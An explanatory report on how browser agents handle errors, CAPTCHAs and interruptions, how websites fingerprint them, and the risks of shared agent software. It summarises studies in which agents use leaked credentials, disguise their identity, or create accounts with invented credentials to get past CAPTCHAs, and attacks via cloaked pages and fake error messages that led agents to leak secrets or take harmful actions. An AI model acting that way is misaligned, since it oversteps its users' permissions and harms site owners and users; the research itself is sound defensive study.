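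Agents need a way to recover from errors because web pages often fail. In a 0.x version of Browser Use, the framework adds the result of each action, including any error, to a history. The standing instructions require the model to judge whether the last action succeeded before it chooses the next one.

The instructions also contain rules for common problems. If part of a page is missing, the model should refresh, scroll or go back. If the page is still loading, it should wait. If it gets stuck at a login or a CAPTCHA (a test meant to tell people from software), it can try another route, such as a different site or a web search. If it notices it is repeating itself, it should change its approach. Nearly all of these rules direct the model to keep going. The main exception is that it should not log in unless it has to, and not at all without credentials.

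An observer can predict an agent's next step only roughly from these prompt rules. If the rule is to "try refreshing, scrolling, or navigating back", the observer can't tell which of the three the agent will choose or how often it will try.

### CAPTCHAs

Agents respond to CAPTCHAs in very different ways. The same Browser Use instructions told the model to attempt a CAPTCHA if possible and otherwise to try something else. By contrast, *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), which proposes a fairer way to test web agents, calls it "both unrealistic and ethically problematic" to expect agents to get past CAPTCHAs on their own. It also found that some testers count a CAPTCHA as a failed task, while others don't report such cases at all. Published success rates are therefore a poor guide to how agents handle CAPTCHAs, even though *BrowserArena* (2025) found CAPTCHAs to be one of three prominent reasons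 agents fail.

*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) recorded how several agents responded to one brand of CAPTCHA. Claude's Chrome extension refused to solve it in 20 separate attempts, and some agents built on Claude models cited safety guidelines against bypassing such checks. Browser Use sometimes found the right box but failed to click it. Skyvern sometimes reloaded the page endlessly, or went to the CAPTCHA maker's website and entered invented credentials to create an account, which no user is likely to have asked for. This seems to be the same persistence that made Skyvern good at getting past menus and forms, but here the site's owner had put the barrier there on purpose.

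In Browser Use 1.0, the model no longer has to handle CAPTCHAs. Zunic explains that the company's hosted browsers solve them automatically by default while the agent waits. The solver doesn't always succeed, and developers can switch it off. If they keep the default, the browser will attempt the CAPTCHA even when the agent's model might have refused.

### When retrying doesn't help

Most earlier tests of how agents handle faults used temporary faults that an agent could often overcome by retrying. In *AgentHeal*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested barriers that stay in place, such as login walls, CAPTCHAs, paywalls and deleted pages. They wrote 225 information requests and ran each in three versions: with no barrier, with a barrier but a legitimate copy of the information elsewhere, and with a barrier and no legitimate copy. In the last version, the right response was to stop and tell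 the user why. They also added 180 barriers recorded from real websites. They tested thirteen models, including several from the second half of 2026, all with the same basic instructions.

On average, the models succeeded in 89.4% of the tasks without a barrier and 43.7% of those with one. They did better on the recorded real websites, at 63.4%, partly because the researchers had filled the artificial search results with misleading look-alike pages, and agents often took their answers from these.

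Agents also broke access rules to get what they wanted, for example by using leaked credentials or disguising what software they were. This happened in 11.0% of runs on the artificial sites and 17.7% on the real ones. The researchers had not told the agents about these rules, and expected them to respect the restrictions that websites themselves signal. The models differed widely:

| Model | Success with a barrier | Stopped and reported correctly when there was no legitimate copy | Broke access rules, artificial sites | Broke access rules, real sites |
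|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 56.9% | 88.0% | 5.5% | 10.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55.8% | 78.2% | 7.1% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.8% | 68.4% | 11.0% | 31.1% |
| MiniMax 3.1 Flash | 27.1% | 19.1% | 28.7% | 42.1% |

The first three models had almost the same success rate. Claude Haiku 5.5 found the information less often than the other two but made up for it by stopping when it should. When there was nothing to find, DeepSeek's model took more than 37 steps on average, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol stopped in fewer than ten.

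Liu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek's model with different instructions and software around it. Adding the access rules and a checklist to its instructions raised its success rate on tasks with a barrier from 57.8% to 70.7% and lowered its rule-breaking from 11.0% to 8.3%. Running it inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, raised success only to 59.8% and left rule-breaking at about 11%. These results come from one model, but they suggest that a framework's written rules for errors can matter more than the rest of its software.

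### Error messages as input from a stranger

A model needs error messages to work out what went wrong, but it can't always trust them. A page's owner writes the errors the page displays, and can write a false one that looks like it came from the browser or the framework.

Even a real error from the agent's own tools can contain text written by an outsider. If a click fails because something is covering the button, for example, a helpful tool will name the covering element, and that name comes from the page's code. agent-browser therefore has a setting, which developers must turn on, that puts markers around error messages, warnings and dialog reports as well as ordinary page text, so that the model can tell which parts came from outside. Under the tool's instructions, models should also treat error overlays, dialog messages and errors in the browser's log as data from the page and not follow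 any instructions in them.

That rule is harder to apply to errors than to other text, because genuine error messages often include instructions, such as to sign in again or reload the page. An agent that ignored them all would get stuck more often, so the model has to judge whether the suggested step makes sense for the task.

Experiments with unreliable tools suggest that models often rely too much on what tools return. The experiments used tools such as web search and file access rather than web pages, so the results apply only indirectly to browsing. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) gave 14 models plausible but false results from three kinds of tool. The models adopted the false result more than a third of the time with every tool, and 68.0% of the time with web search. Some models' written reasoning cast doubt on the false result, or even included the correct answer,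 but they still gave the user the false one. In *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), agents that repeatedly received misleading information from a tool did worse than agents with no tool feedback. The misled agents partly recovered if they later received accurate information.

*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of false errors. It gave ten models everyday tasks with real, working tools and added malicious tools. In one part of the test, a tool returned an invented error message that demanded an unrelated and harmful action. On average, agents carried out that action 39.2% of the time.

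Individual models differed widely from that average. The false errors succeeded 85.3% of the time against DeepSeek-V3.1, 65.9% against Claude 4 Sonnet, 19.0% against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.3% against GPT-5. All ten models had the same standing instructions, so the difference came from the models. GPT-5 was vulnerable in another part of the test, where it handed over information that a tool didn't need in 98.8% of attempts. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the attacker controlled a tool that the user had installed, whereas a website normally has no such control. Still, as with pop-ups, a false error that usually works on one model may almost never work on another.

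## Can a website recognise an agent, and has anyone attacked agents this way at scale?

In controlled tests, researchers can almost always recognize agents they have already studied. Recognition is much harder on ordinary web traffic, and no published report seems to confirm a mass attack that exploited a shared routine for handling interruptions. The attacks on agents that researchers have found on the live web are mostly crude instructions in a page's text or code, and few aim at theft.

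How much a website's owner needs to know about a visitor depends on what the owner wants to do. A news site that charges agents for access only needs to detect that the visitor is an agent. An attacker needs to know the framework to exploit a driver default or a handler, and the model to exploit a model habit. Some tricks, such as the inflated checkout total in Shi and colleagues' experiment, don't require recognising the visitor.

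### Telling agents, frameworks and models apart

Three research teams published fingerprinting experiments in 2026. Each trained a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples to sort visits into groups.

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) tested whether a website can tell agents from people and from each other. They ran seven agents, including Browser Use, Skyvern, ChatGPT Agent and Comet, about 1,000 times each on a website they had built. The agents booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum, and 56 students did the same tasks on their own computers. Their classifier used technical traits of the browser and behavior on the page.

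*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) looked more directly at frameworks. The researchers gave AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern the same model, so the model couldn't explain any differences among these three. They also tested the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents, each with its own company's model, as well as 30 people and three ordinary web crawlers (programs that collect pages automatically). Each agent made 30 visits to a seven-page test site.

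*Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues at Oxford, 2026) assumes that a site already knows its visitor is an agent and tests whether the site can identify the model. The researchers ran 14 models on one framework, Midscene.js, and gave them tasks on the live Wikipedia and Amazon websites. The classifier used only the agents' actions on the page and their timing.

| Study | Groups | Score in the original setting | Score in a harder setting |
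|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Seven agents and people | 100% with both kinds of evidence, 82% with browser traits alone | 93% to 97% on a kind of task missing from the training data |
| Kang and colleagues | Six agents and people | 100% on complete visits | Just over 60% after three requests to the site |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | 14 models on one framework | 75% on average, 96% for the easiest model on one set of tasks | Near chance on another framework |

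The scores are F1 scores, which are high only when a classifier finds most members of a group and rarely puts outsiders in it.

The result for AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern is the clearest evidence that a framework leaves recognizable signs of its own, because all three ran the same model. One company supplies both the framework and the model for most of the other agents, so their results don't show which of the two the classifier recognized.

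Identifying the model is harder. The classifier averaged 75%, about ten times what guessing would give, but only on the framework it was trained on. On a second framework, Browser Use, it did little better than chance. Training on both frameworks brought the scores back to 74–81%. An attacker would therefore need examples of each combination of model and framework.

Identifying the model also takes time. The average score was 27% after ten recorded events, 56% after 50 and 72% after 100. Cookie banners and many pop-ups appear before a visitor has done anything, when the site's owner has the least evidence of which model is visiting.

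### Why recognition is harder on real traffic

In the main tests, every visitor belonged to a group that the classifier had already seen, but new agents appear all the time on the open web. Lugoloobi and colleagues therefore left one model at a time out of the training data and checked whether the classifier recognised it as unfamiliar. The classifier did somewhat better than chance for most models, but for Seed-2.0-Lite, the model with the 96% score, it did worse than chance on three of the four sets of tasks.

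A website that correctly identified Browser Use would also need to know the release to predict what happens to an "Are you sure?" box. None of the three teams tried to tell releases apart. Wang and colleagues tested Browser Use 0.9.2, which predates the redesign in version 1.0, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their classifier on later versions of any agent.

Some of the evidence may also apply only to the test sites. Four of the six agents in Kang and colleagues' experiment skipped the last page in all 30 visits, and the classifier could use which pages a visitor had opened. That clue would be missing on a site with different pages. Wang and colleagues found that behavior alone gave a nearly perfect score on familiar tasks but only 63% to 80% on an unfamiliar one. Adding browser traits raised this to at least 93%, but the agents were still running on the same few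 computers and cloud systems as in training, so the classifier was probably partly recognizing the machines.

Agents are also much rarer on most websites than in these experiments. Wang and colleagues tested their classifier on about 110 human sessions that they had set aside, and it identified all of them correctly. With a sample that small, the true error rate for human visits could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, a website with 100,000 visits, 1,000 of them from agents, would mistake nearly 3,000 human visits for agents, and most of the visits it flagged would be human. A shop that blocked agents would turn away customers. A criminal who wanted to show a hostile page only to agents would also show it to thousands of people, any of whom might report it.

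Common protections currently recognize few agents. Wang and colleagues switched on Cloudflare's free tools against AI bots and sent all seven agents to the site. Only Manus failed to complete its tasks, probably because it identifies itself to Cloudflare. Cloudflare's paid products may do better.

### How an agent can prove who it is

Many site owners have honest reasons to recognise agents. They may want to stop programs from copying their articles, charge for access, keep agents out of their visitor statistics, or admit an agent that a customer has sent to buy something. An agent can state its name in each request, but any other program can use the same name.

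Web Bot Auth solves this problem with digital signatures:

1. The agent's operator creates two matching keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a known web address.
2. The operator's software uses the private key to sign part of each request to a website.
3. The website, or a company that protects it, fetches the public key and checks the signature.

Another program can copy the agent's name but can't produce the signature without the private key. In August 2025, Cloudflare created a category for agents that sign their requests this way and act for individual users. Lee's *The age of agents* lists the first four as ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, and the hosted browser services Browserbase and Anchor Browser. A hosted service signs for all its customers, so its signature identifies the service, not the framework or model a particular customer uses. A valid signature also doesn't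 show whether someone has misled the agent.

Proof of identity can greatly affect an agent's access to websites. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) compared what 4,705 popular websites sent to a browser with what they sent to the same software under other names. When the software called itself ChatGPT's page fetcher, 21% of the sites refused it, but only 5.7% refused it as an unknown research bot. Most refusals of AI names came from sites whose published bot rules did not forbid those names.

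The researchers then had Anthropic's real page fetcher try 180 pages that had blocked their imitation of it. The real fetcher sends its requests from network addresses that Anthropic publishes, so websites can check them. It received 77% of the pages, and sites blocked only 2%. Most of the rest were pages the fetcher itself would not open. Most of these sites had apparently blocked the imitation because it couldn't prove it was Anthropic's fetcher. The test covered one company's tool, which reads pages but does not click through them, so results may differ for agents that shop or fill in forms.

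Developers who can't prove their agent's identity therefore have a reason to hide it. Chen and colleagues found that most refusals disappeared when the same software stopped using an AI name. They recommend signatures because these would let small developers prove their identity without owning a block of network addresses.

But Web Bot Auth is voluntary. Wang and colleagues list Atlas, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern among the agents that did not take part, and those that do can choose which requests to sign. Bot detection companies therefore still look for other signs. Fingerprint, for example, checks signatures where they exist and recognizes some unsigned agents, such as Meta Muse and Grok Bot, from signals in the browser. It labels these unsigned agents "bad" because they have not proved who they are, though according to its documentation they aren't necessarily malicious. A site that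 relied on this label alone would block harmless agents that hadn't signed their requests.

### Does open identification help an attacker?

A malicious website can check an agent's signature as easily as a legitimate one can. The attacker then knows for certain who operates the agent, without training a classifier or mistaking people for agents. Lugoloobi and colleagues point out that attackers who know the model can choose attacks that already work on it instead of running a long, conspicuous search.

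How much a signature reveals depends on who signs. OpenAI supplies both the framework and the model for ChatGPT agent, so its signature narrows down both. A Browserbase signature reveals little about the model, but it does point to one shared routine, Browserbase's default of dismissing dialogs.

Signing probably adds little risk for shared routines. The fingerprinting experiments show that sites can recognise unsigned agents too, and an attack through a cookie banner works without recognising the agent at all. Recognition matters more to an attacker who has something to hide from people. An agent's user might notice a page that demands a password for no good reason, but not if the site shows that page only to the agent.

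### Pages that only agents see

Cloaking means showing different pages to different visitors. Dishonest site owners have long used it to show search engines a more attractive page than the one people get. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) warned that websites could do the same to agents, because agents built on the same software look alike and differ from human visitors. A site could show agents a page designed to manipulate them while hiding it from people and security scanners, who would get a harmless page.

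Zychlinski, who works at the software company JFrog, tested this on an internal website. When the site detected an agent, it served a page containing a request for a secret stored on the user's computer. Cursor, a coding tool, revealed the secret with each of the three 2025 models he tried. He controlled the site, and he does not report how many times he ran the test.

More than a year later, Chen and colleagues looked for agent-only pages on the live web. They fetched each page several times as an ordinary browser to measure how much it changed by itself, then counted only differences larger than that. Without this step, advertisements and headlines that change between visits would have caused many false alarms.

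One study found that 3% to 5% of 4,705 popular sites sent altered pages to software with an AI name. Most of these differences were harmless. An unknown research bot received altered pages from 2.9% of the sites, so the AI name made a difference of less than two percentage points. Only four sites sent agents text addressed to AI systems that was missing from the browser's copy. Two offered documentation for coding agents, and one had an introduction for AI readers.

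The fourth site, a major news publisher, sent agents a page with a bank's sponsored text that neither people nor Google's search crawler received. An agent that summarized this page could pass the bank's advertising on to its user as news. So agent-only pages exist outside demonstrations, but the clearest case is commercial, and none of the four sites seems to have been trying to steal anything.

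This search could have missed criminal pages. The researchers mostly examined popular websites, opened at most three pages on each, and gave the site a name to react to. A malicious site that recognizes agents by their behavior might have shown them nothing unusual.

Chen and colleagues found 77 sites whose pages matched their list of typical phrases addressed to AI. Of these, 76 sent the same text to ordinary browsers, so a site evidently doesn't need to recognise agents to write for them.

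### What researchers have found outside the laboratory

Nearly all the successful attacks described so far, including LayerX's theft of login credentials and the University of Washington attack on Atlas, happened in researchers' controlled tests. Flaws in real frameworks pose a more direct risk because people are using the affected software.

One such flaw came to light in Browser Use in May 2025. The framework lets developers restrict an agent to a list of permitted websites. The security company ARIMLABS found that Browser Use misread certain web addresses, so an agent could end up on a site outside the list. The fault was in this safeguard, not in a response to an interruption. ARIMLABS counted more than 1,500 AI projects that used the framework. Only those that relied on the list were at risk, but they all had the same weakness. Browser Use corrected the error in version 0.1.45, and each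 project then had to install the update. There seems to be no published report of a criminal using the flaw.

Prompt injection is the only kind of attack on agents that researchers have measured across the live web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from a public archive for known phrases and checked the matches. They confirmed 12,075 cases on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387 cases.

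More than half of these instructions were meant to disrupt AI systems, usually by making them produce nonsense. Thousands of others were defensive, such as orders not to reuse personal information or requests that would expose a visitor as an AI. About 1,500 were meant to improve the reputation of a product, a source or a job applicant. Only 13 were requests for secrets, and some of those were only for the AI system's standing instructions.

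The wording was repetitive, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the cases. This is partly because the search could only find variations on known phrases. A careful attacker would avoid those phrases, so the true number of cases is higher by an unknown amount.

The instructions also rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models pages that contained them and asked for a summary. Smaller models followed the instructions in up to 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text, and in about 1% or less when the page kept some of its structure. An agent that can click and buy has more ways to do harm than a model writing a summary, but it would first have to follow the instructions.

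Google searched several editions of the same archive and came to similar conclusions in April 2026. It found mostly pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and efforts to keep AI systems away. The few attempts at data theft were unsophisticated, and one was clearly a website author's experiment. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the number of cases, so the rise could represent only a handful of pages. The archive also leaves out most social media.

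Security companies that look specifically at malicious websites report more serious aims. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by the research team of Palo Alto Networks, describes hidden instructions meant to promote a phishing site or trigger payments. In one case from December 2025, the page behind a fraudulent advertisement contained text meant to persuade an AI reviewer to approve the ad. Unit 42, whose parent company sells protection against these attacks, concludes that criminals are actively using prompt injection. The pages show criminal intent, but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such text fooling an AI ad reviewer.

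None of these searches found a mass attack through a shared interruption routine, but they were poorly suited to finding one because they looked for text addressed to AI systems, which such an attack would not need. The closest thing to large-scale exploitation is probably already happening on legitimate websites, whose cookie banners collect acceptances from agents as well as people.

### Invented package names

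Coding models provide a better-measured example of a predictable response that outsiders could exploit. Programmers often install packages of ready-made code from public collections, and models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. Anyone can publish malicious code under an invented name and wait for a programmer or coding agent to install it.

This attack is only worthwhile if models invent the same names repeatedly. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2025) had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code. At least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The researchers then took 500 prompts that had produced invented names and ran each one ten more times. The models repeated 43% of the names in all ten runs and never repeated 39% of them.

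The models in that experiment are old, and newer ones may well invent fewer package names. But an invented name that a model repeats ten times out of ten is about as predictable as a handler, even though no developer wrote a rule for it.

The attacker doesn't need to fingerprint agents here, because only someone whose model has invented the package name will ask for it. The harm is also more direct than with a cookie banner, since installing a package can run the attacker's code on the user's computer. An agent can catch an invented name by checking that the package exists, but that check stops helping once someone has registered the name.

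## Does sharing the same code make all agents less safe?

Agents that share code tend to fail together, but each one doesn't necessarily fail more often. A shared routine can make every agent safer, as the check that ties a password to one website does. But one mistake in a shared routine affects many people at once, which also gives attackers more reason to look for it. Security researchers debated the same question about Microsoft Windows two decades ago, and much of that debate applies to agents.

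### The case against monoculture

In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that the dominance of Windows put society at risk. They cited a market estimate that Windows had 94% of US consumer sales in 2002. Their publisher was a computer industry association that had warned about software monopolies during the US antitrust case against Microsoft.

Their main example was the worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. They wrote that worms such as Nimda and Slammer spread quickly because the worms "did not have to guess much about the target computers". Nearly all the machines had the same flaws, so an attack that worked on one would work on the next.

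A company can prepare for a broken disk by keeping a spare computer, but if both computers run the same software, an attack that disables the first will also disable the spare. A spare protects against such an attack only if it runs different software. Geer and colleagues therefore proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or critical industry.

They also claimed, with less evidence, that Microsoft's code was unusually bad. That is a separate point, since a program can be common without being bad. They used the size of the code and a rule of thumb about complexity to estimate that Microsoft's products had 15 to 35 times as many flaws as competitors' products, without counting any flaws.

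### Schneier's second thoughts

Bruce Schneier co-wrote the 2003 report with six others. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) still thought monocultures were dangerous but found three flaws in the argument.

Computers with the same software still differ in other ways, such as their firewalls, settings and updates. The Storm worm infected between one and ten million computers, at most about 1% of the more than one billion it could have infected. Agents on one framework also differ in their models, tasks, settings and versions. For example, the flaw that ARIMLABS found in Browser Use endangered only the projects that relied on the framework's list of permitted websites.

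Schneier's second objection is that diversity costs money. A company that runs two operating systems needs staff who understand both, and one system secured by experts is safer than two set up by less expert staff. Shared code can also get more scrutiny, and one fix can serve everyone. Browser Use had to fix its flaw only once. But a fix helps only those who install it. Geer and colleagues pointed out that Microsoft's patch for the flaw Slammer exploited was six months old when the worm struck. Developers who pin their agents to an old release of a framework could likewise remain exposed to flaws that have already been fixed.

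His third objection is that two or three varieties give little protection, and a network that contains all of them can be attacked through any one. For agents, this depends on whether they are connected. Suppose each of three frameworks has an independent 10% chance of containing a serious flaw that lets an attacker in. A company that uses one framework has a 10% chance of being exposed. If it uses all three, and every agent can reach the same customer records, the chance that an attacker can get in through at least one framework rises to 27%.

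The result is different for three unrelated people. Each has a 10% chance of harm whichever framework they choose, but the chance that all three are harmed is 10% if they choose the same one and 0.1% if they choose different ones. A diversity of frameworks can therefore protect the public while making a single company less safe, so companies may have little reason to pay for it.

### When is uniform software safer?

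The US Air Force faced this choice in 2007, when it planned to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. Cornell computer scientists Ken Birman and Fred Schneider held a workshop on the plan. The resulting report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), distinguishes three kinds of attack, which have rough equivalents among agents.

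| Kind of attack | What it exploits | Effect of uniform software | Possible equivalent in agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Mistakes in how someone set up a computer | Helps, because experts can prepare one setup carefully | A developer stores a password without tying it to a website |
| Technology | Errors in the software's design or code | Hurts, because every computer has the same error | A handler presses OK on every dialog |
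| Trust | Computers that trust each other too much | Helps, because there are fewer different ways in | Several agents use the same mailbox or memory |

The workshop's participants recommended that the Air Force go ahead, mainly because they believed configuration attacks were the most common. They had no data to check this. They also expected attackers to turn to the other two kinds once configuration attacks stopped working.

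To limit technology attacks, they recommended artificial diversity. Each time a program starts, the computer randomly rearranges where it keeps things in memory, without changing what the program does. An attack that depends on the usual arrangement then tends to crash the program instead of taking control of it. Birman and Schneider's later article *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009) called a monoculture with this kind of automated diversity "a very sensible defense". Microsoft had already announced in March 2006 that it would add this memory rearrangement to Windows Vista. According to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), Geer, who had lost his job after co-writing the 2003 report, took Microsoft's new direction as "total vindication".

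This compromise does little to protect shared routines, because scrambling a program's memory leaves its behavior unchanged. A framework that accepts every dialog would still do so. Schneider's workshop report acknowledges that, for web standards, artificial diversity doesn't defend against attacks that exploit what an interface is designed to do. For diversity to protect agents from such attacks, developers would have to make them respond differently from one another, and some of those responses would be worse.

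### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Another way to get diversity is N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification, and a computer runs them all and uses the majority's answer. Engineers used a two-program version of this idea in the Airbus A310's flap controls. The method works best if the programs fail independently, meaning that a mistake in one doesn't change the chance of a mistake in the others.

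In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the project with each other. Every program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

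The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst failed less than 1% of its tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 tests, as calculated from the published statistics.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. For example, each program had to recognize when three points lay on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is 0 degrees if the other two lie on the same side of it and 180 degrees if they lie on opposite sides. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them.

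Supporters of N-version programming disputed the work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. The original experiment tested one small program, and Knight and Leveson concluded that engineers who assumed that versions fail independently would overestimate how reliable their systems were. They wrote that this did not make the method useless.

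### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents instead of students. They used 69 combinations of five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages. Forty-eight of the programs passed the first 200 tests and went on to the million tests.

Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. That ratio of 3.7 is lower than in 1986, but it probably understates the problem because one program failed 10,469 times, which raised the number of joint failures expected by chance. Within each language, joint failures were 17 to 155 times as common as expected if failures were independent.

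Programs from different agent products often failed exactly the same tests. This happened in 87 of the 158 cross-product pairs in which both programs failed at least once. The most common error was again in geometry. Programs had to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many measured the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than necessary. The error was not universal, since none of the programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the first tests failed later.

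Ron and colleagues then combined the programs in every possible group of three and took a majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, which they call the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. But most of the gain came from outvoting the one very bad program, and leaving it out would have lowered the average for single programs to about 173. Voting also cut the worst result from 10,469 failures to 419, but it can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share. The experiment used one specification and ran each combination once, so the exact numbers could easily change.

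Coding agents weaken Schneier's objection about cost. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out that writing several versions of a program used to multiply the cost by about the number of versions, and that language models have made the extra versions far cheaper to write. But someone still has to maintain and secure each version, which was Schneier's main concern.

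The experiment suggests that dialog handlers in agent frameworks may not differ much even when developers write them separately. If a thousand developers each ask a coding agent to write one, many could end up with the same rule, perhaps copied from the same example in the documentation. Researchers don't seem to have tested this.

### How correlation changes a bad day

The effect of shared failures is easier to see with numbers. The ones below are illustrative and don't come from measurements of agents.

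Suppose that each of 100 agents has a 10% chance of failing on a given day. On average, ten fail per day, however closely their failures are linked. What changes is how far a single day can stray from ten. Let p be each agent's chance of failing, n the number of agents, and r the correlation between any two of them, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The share of agents that fails then has a variance of

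p(1 − p) × [1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r]

The 1/n in the brackets comes from each agent's own luck, which averages out as the number of agents grows. The part with r comes from pairs of agents that fail together, and it hardly shrinks. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures the typical distance from the average.

The last two columns of the table depend on one more assumption, that all the agents have the same outcome on a fraction r of days and each succeeds or fails independently on the other days.

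| Correlation (r) | Standard deviation of the share that fails | Days when all 100 fail | Days when none fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 percentage points | Practically never | About 1 in 38,000 |
| 0.5 | 21 percentage points | 1 in 20 | 9 in 20 |
| 1 | 30 percentage points | 1 in 10 | 9 in 10 |

When failures are linked, there are more days with none and more days with many. This is worse overall only if harm grows faster than the number of failures. If each failure is a wrong purchase that the shop refunds, 100 failures in one day do about as much harm as ten a day for ten days. But if 100 in one day overwhelm the people who have to fix them, they do more harm than the same number spread over ten days.

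Adding agents doesn't solve the problem. With 10,000 agents instead of 100, the standard deviation falls to 0.3 percentage points if failures are independent, but stays at about 21 if the correlation is 0.5. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve researchers writing in their own names, reach a similar result in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* for agents that share an AI model. In their mathematical models, the shared model creates a risk that remains however many agents there are. They conclude that regulators should limit dependence on any single model in advance, because monitoring can't remove this risk. That conclusion depends partly on their assumption that nobody can stop an irreversible action by reviewing it first. The assumption fits an agent that acts unsupervised better than one that needs approval before making a payment.

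### What does an attacker gain from shared code?

So far the example has assumed that failures happen by chance, at the same 10% rate whether or not agents share code. An attacker can change that rate, because an attack on a shared routine costs about the same however many agents use it. An attack that would lose money on a rare framework may therefore be profitable on a popular one. If popularity attracts attackers, each agent's chance of failing rises, and so does the average loss. Nagaraj and Lee get the same result when they add an attacker whose prize grows with the number of agents while the cost stays fixed, though their numbers are also illustrative.

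When agents run different code, an attacker has to do new work for each kind of agent. But shared code also helps defenders, because one careful security review by a framework's developers can benefit all its users.

Attackers may need very little effort to study a routine in open-source code. Anyone can read a handler that presses OK on every dialog, so reusing that work against more victims saves little. The number of victims matters more when an attack needs a lot of testing, such as a pop-up whose wording only works on some models.

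An attacker can also profit from a group of agents that fail independently, as long as each agent is likely to fail. Suppose each of 100 agents has an 85% chance of accepting a site's cookies, and their choices are independent. The site can expect about 85 acceptances, give or take four. Correlation matters more to whoever has to deal with a sudden wave of failures, such as a bank or a framework's developers.

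### When everyone uses the same model

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) described a related problem in automated decisions, called algorithmic monoculture, in which competing organizations rely on the same algorithm and so make the same mistakes. If five banks use the same model to assess loans, someone who applies to all five has something closer to one chance than five. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explains that the shared algorithm can look like the best choice for each organization and still leave society worse off than several independent, less consistent judges would.

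Later researchers tested whether sharing only part of a system has the same effect. According to Cohen and colleagues, Bommasani and others measured in 2022 how often different systems reject the same people, and their results supported the idea that shared components, such as a pre-trained model, make this more likely. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes similar evidence from language models. In one analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine models, at least 62% had security flaws, and the models made broadly the same errors. Goel and others found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If that also holds for web agents, better models could make each agent safer while making the remaining failures more alike.

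*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists "monoculture collapse" among six main ways in which a company's agents can fail as a group. The term means that agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. For example, an agent that checks another agent's purchases may miss an overcharge that the first one missed.

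Asking the same model several times may help with some errors but not others, though the evidence from Cohen and colleagues covers only simple programs that learn to sort cases into two groups. Some of these programs' errors come from randomness in the learning process. If a program gets a case wrong only on some training runs, several runs are much less likely to all get it wrong. Other errors come from gaps in the data. If the training data contain no example of a rare kind of case, every run may get it wrong, and only more data will help.

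The same distinction probably matters for agents, although the proofs don't cover them. A second attempt might catch a model that clicks a misleading pop-up half the time, but the models that always paid Shi and colleagues' inflated total would almost certainly have paid it again.

### What the AI Agent Index counts

The clearest sign of a monoculture among agents comes from Staufer and colleagues, who found that nearly all of 30 leading agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. They selected the 30 from 95 candidates, using products available by the end of 2025. Twelve of the 30 are chat programs with tools, 13 automate office work, and only five are mainly browser agents.

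The index doesn't measure how many agents share a framework. Staufer and colleagues deliberately left out software that only developers can use, and they relied on public information without testing how the agents behave. Two products in the index could use the same dialog handler, or handlers that do opposite things, and a reader might not be able to tell from the entries.

A model's family also doesn't determine its behavior. GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o belong to the same family, but only GPT-4o clicked Shi and colleagues' standard pop-up. Models from all three families usually accepted cookies, so a 50% limit on any one family's share, like the limit Geer and colleagues proposed for operating systems, would have made little difference to that result.

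### Which layer is the real monoculture?

Agents can share a model, a framework, a browser-automation library or a hosted browser, and different interruptions reveal different kinds of sharing.

| Response | Where the uniformity probably comes from | How alike agents are |
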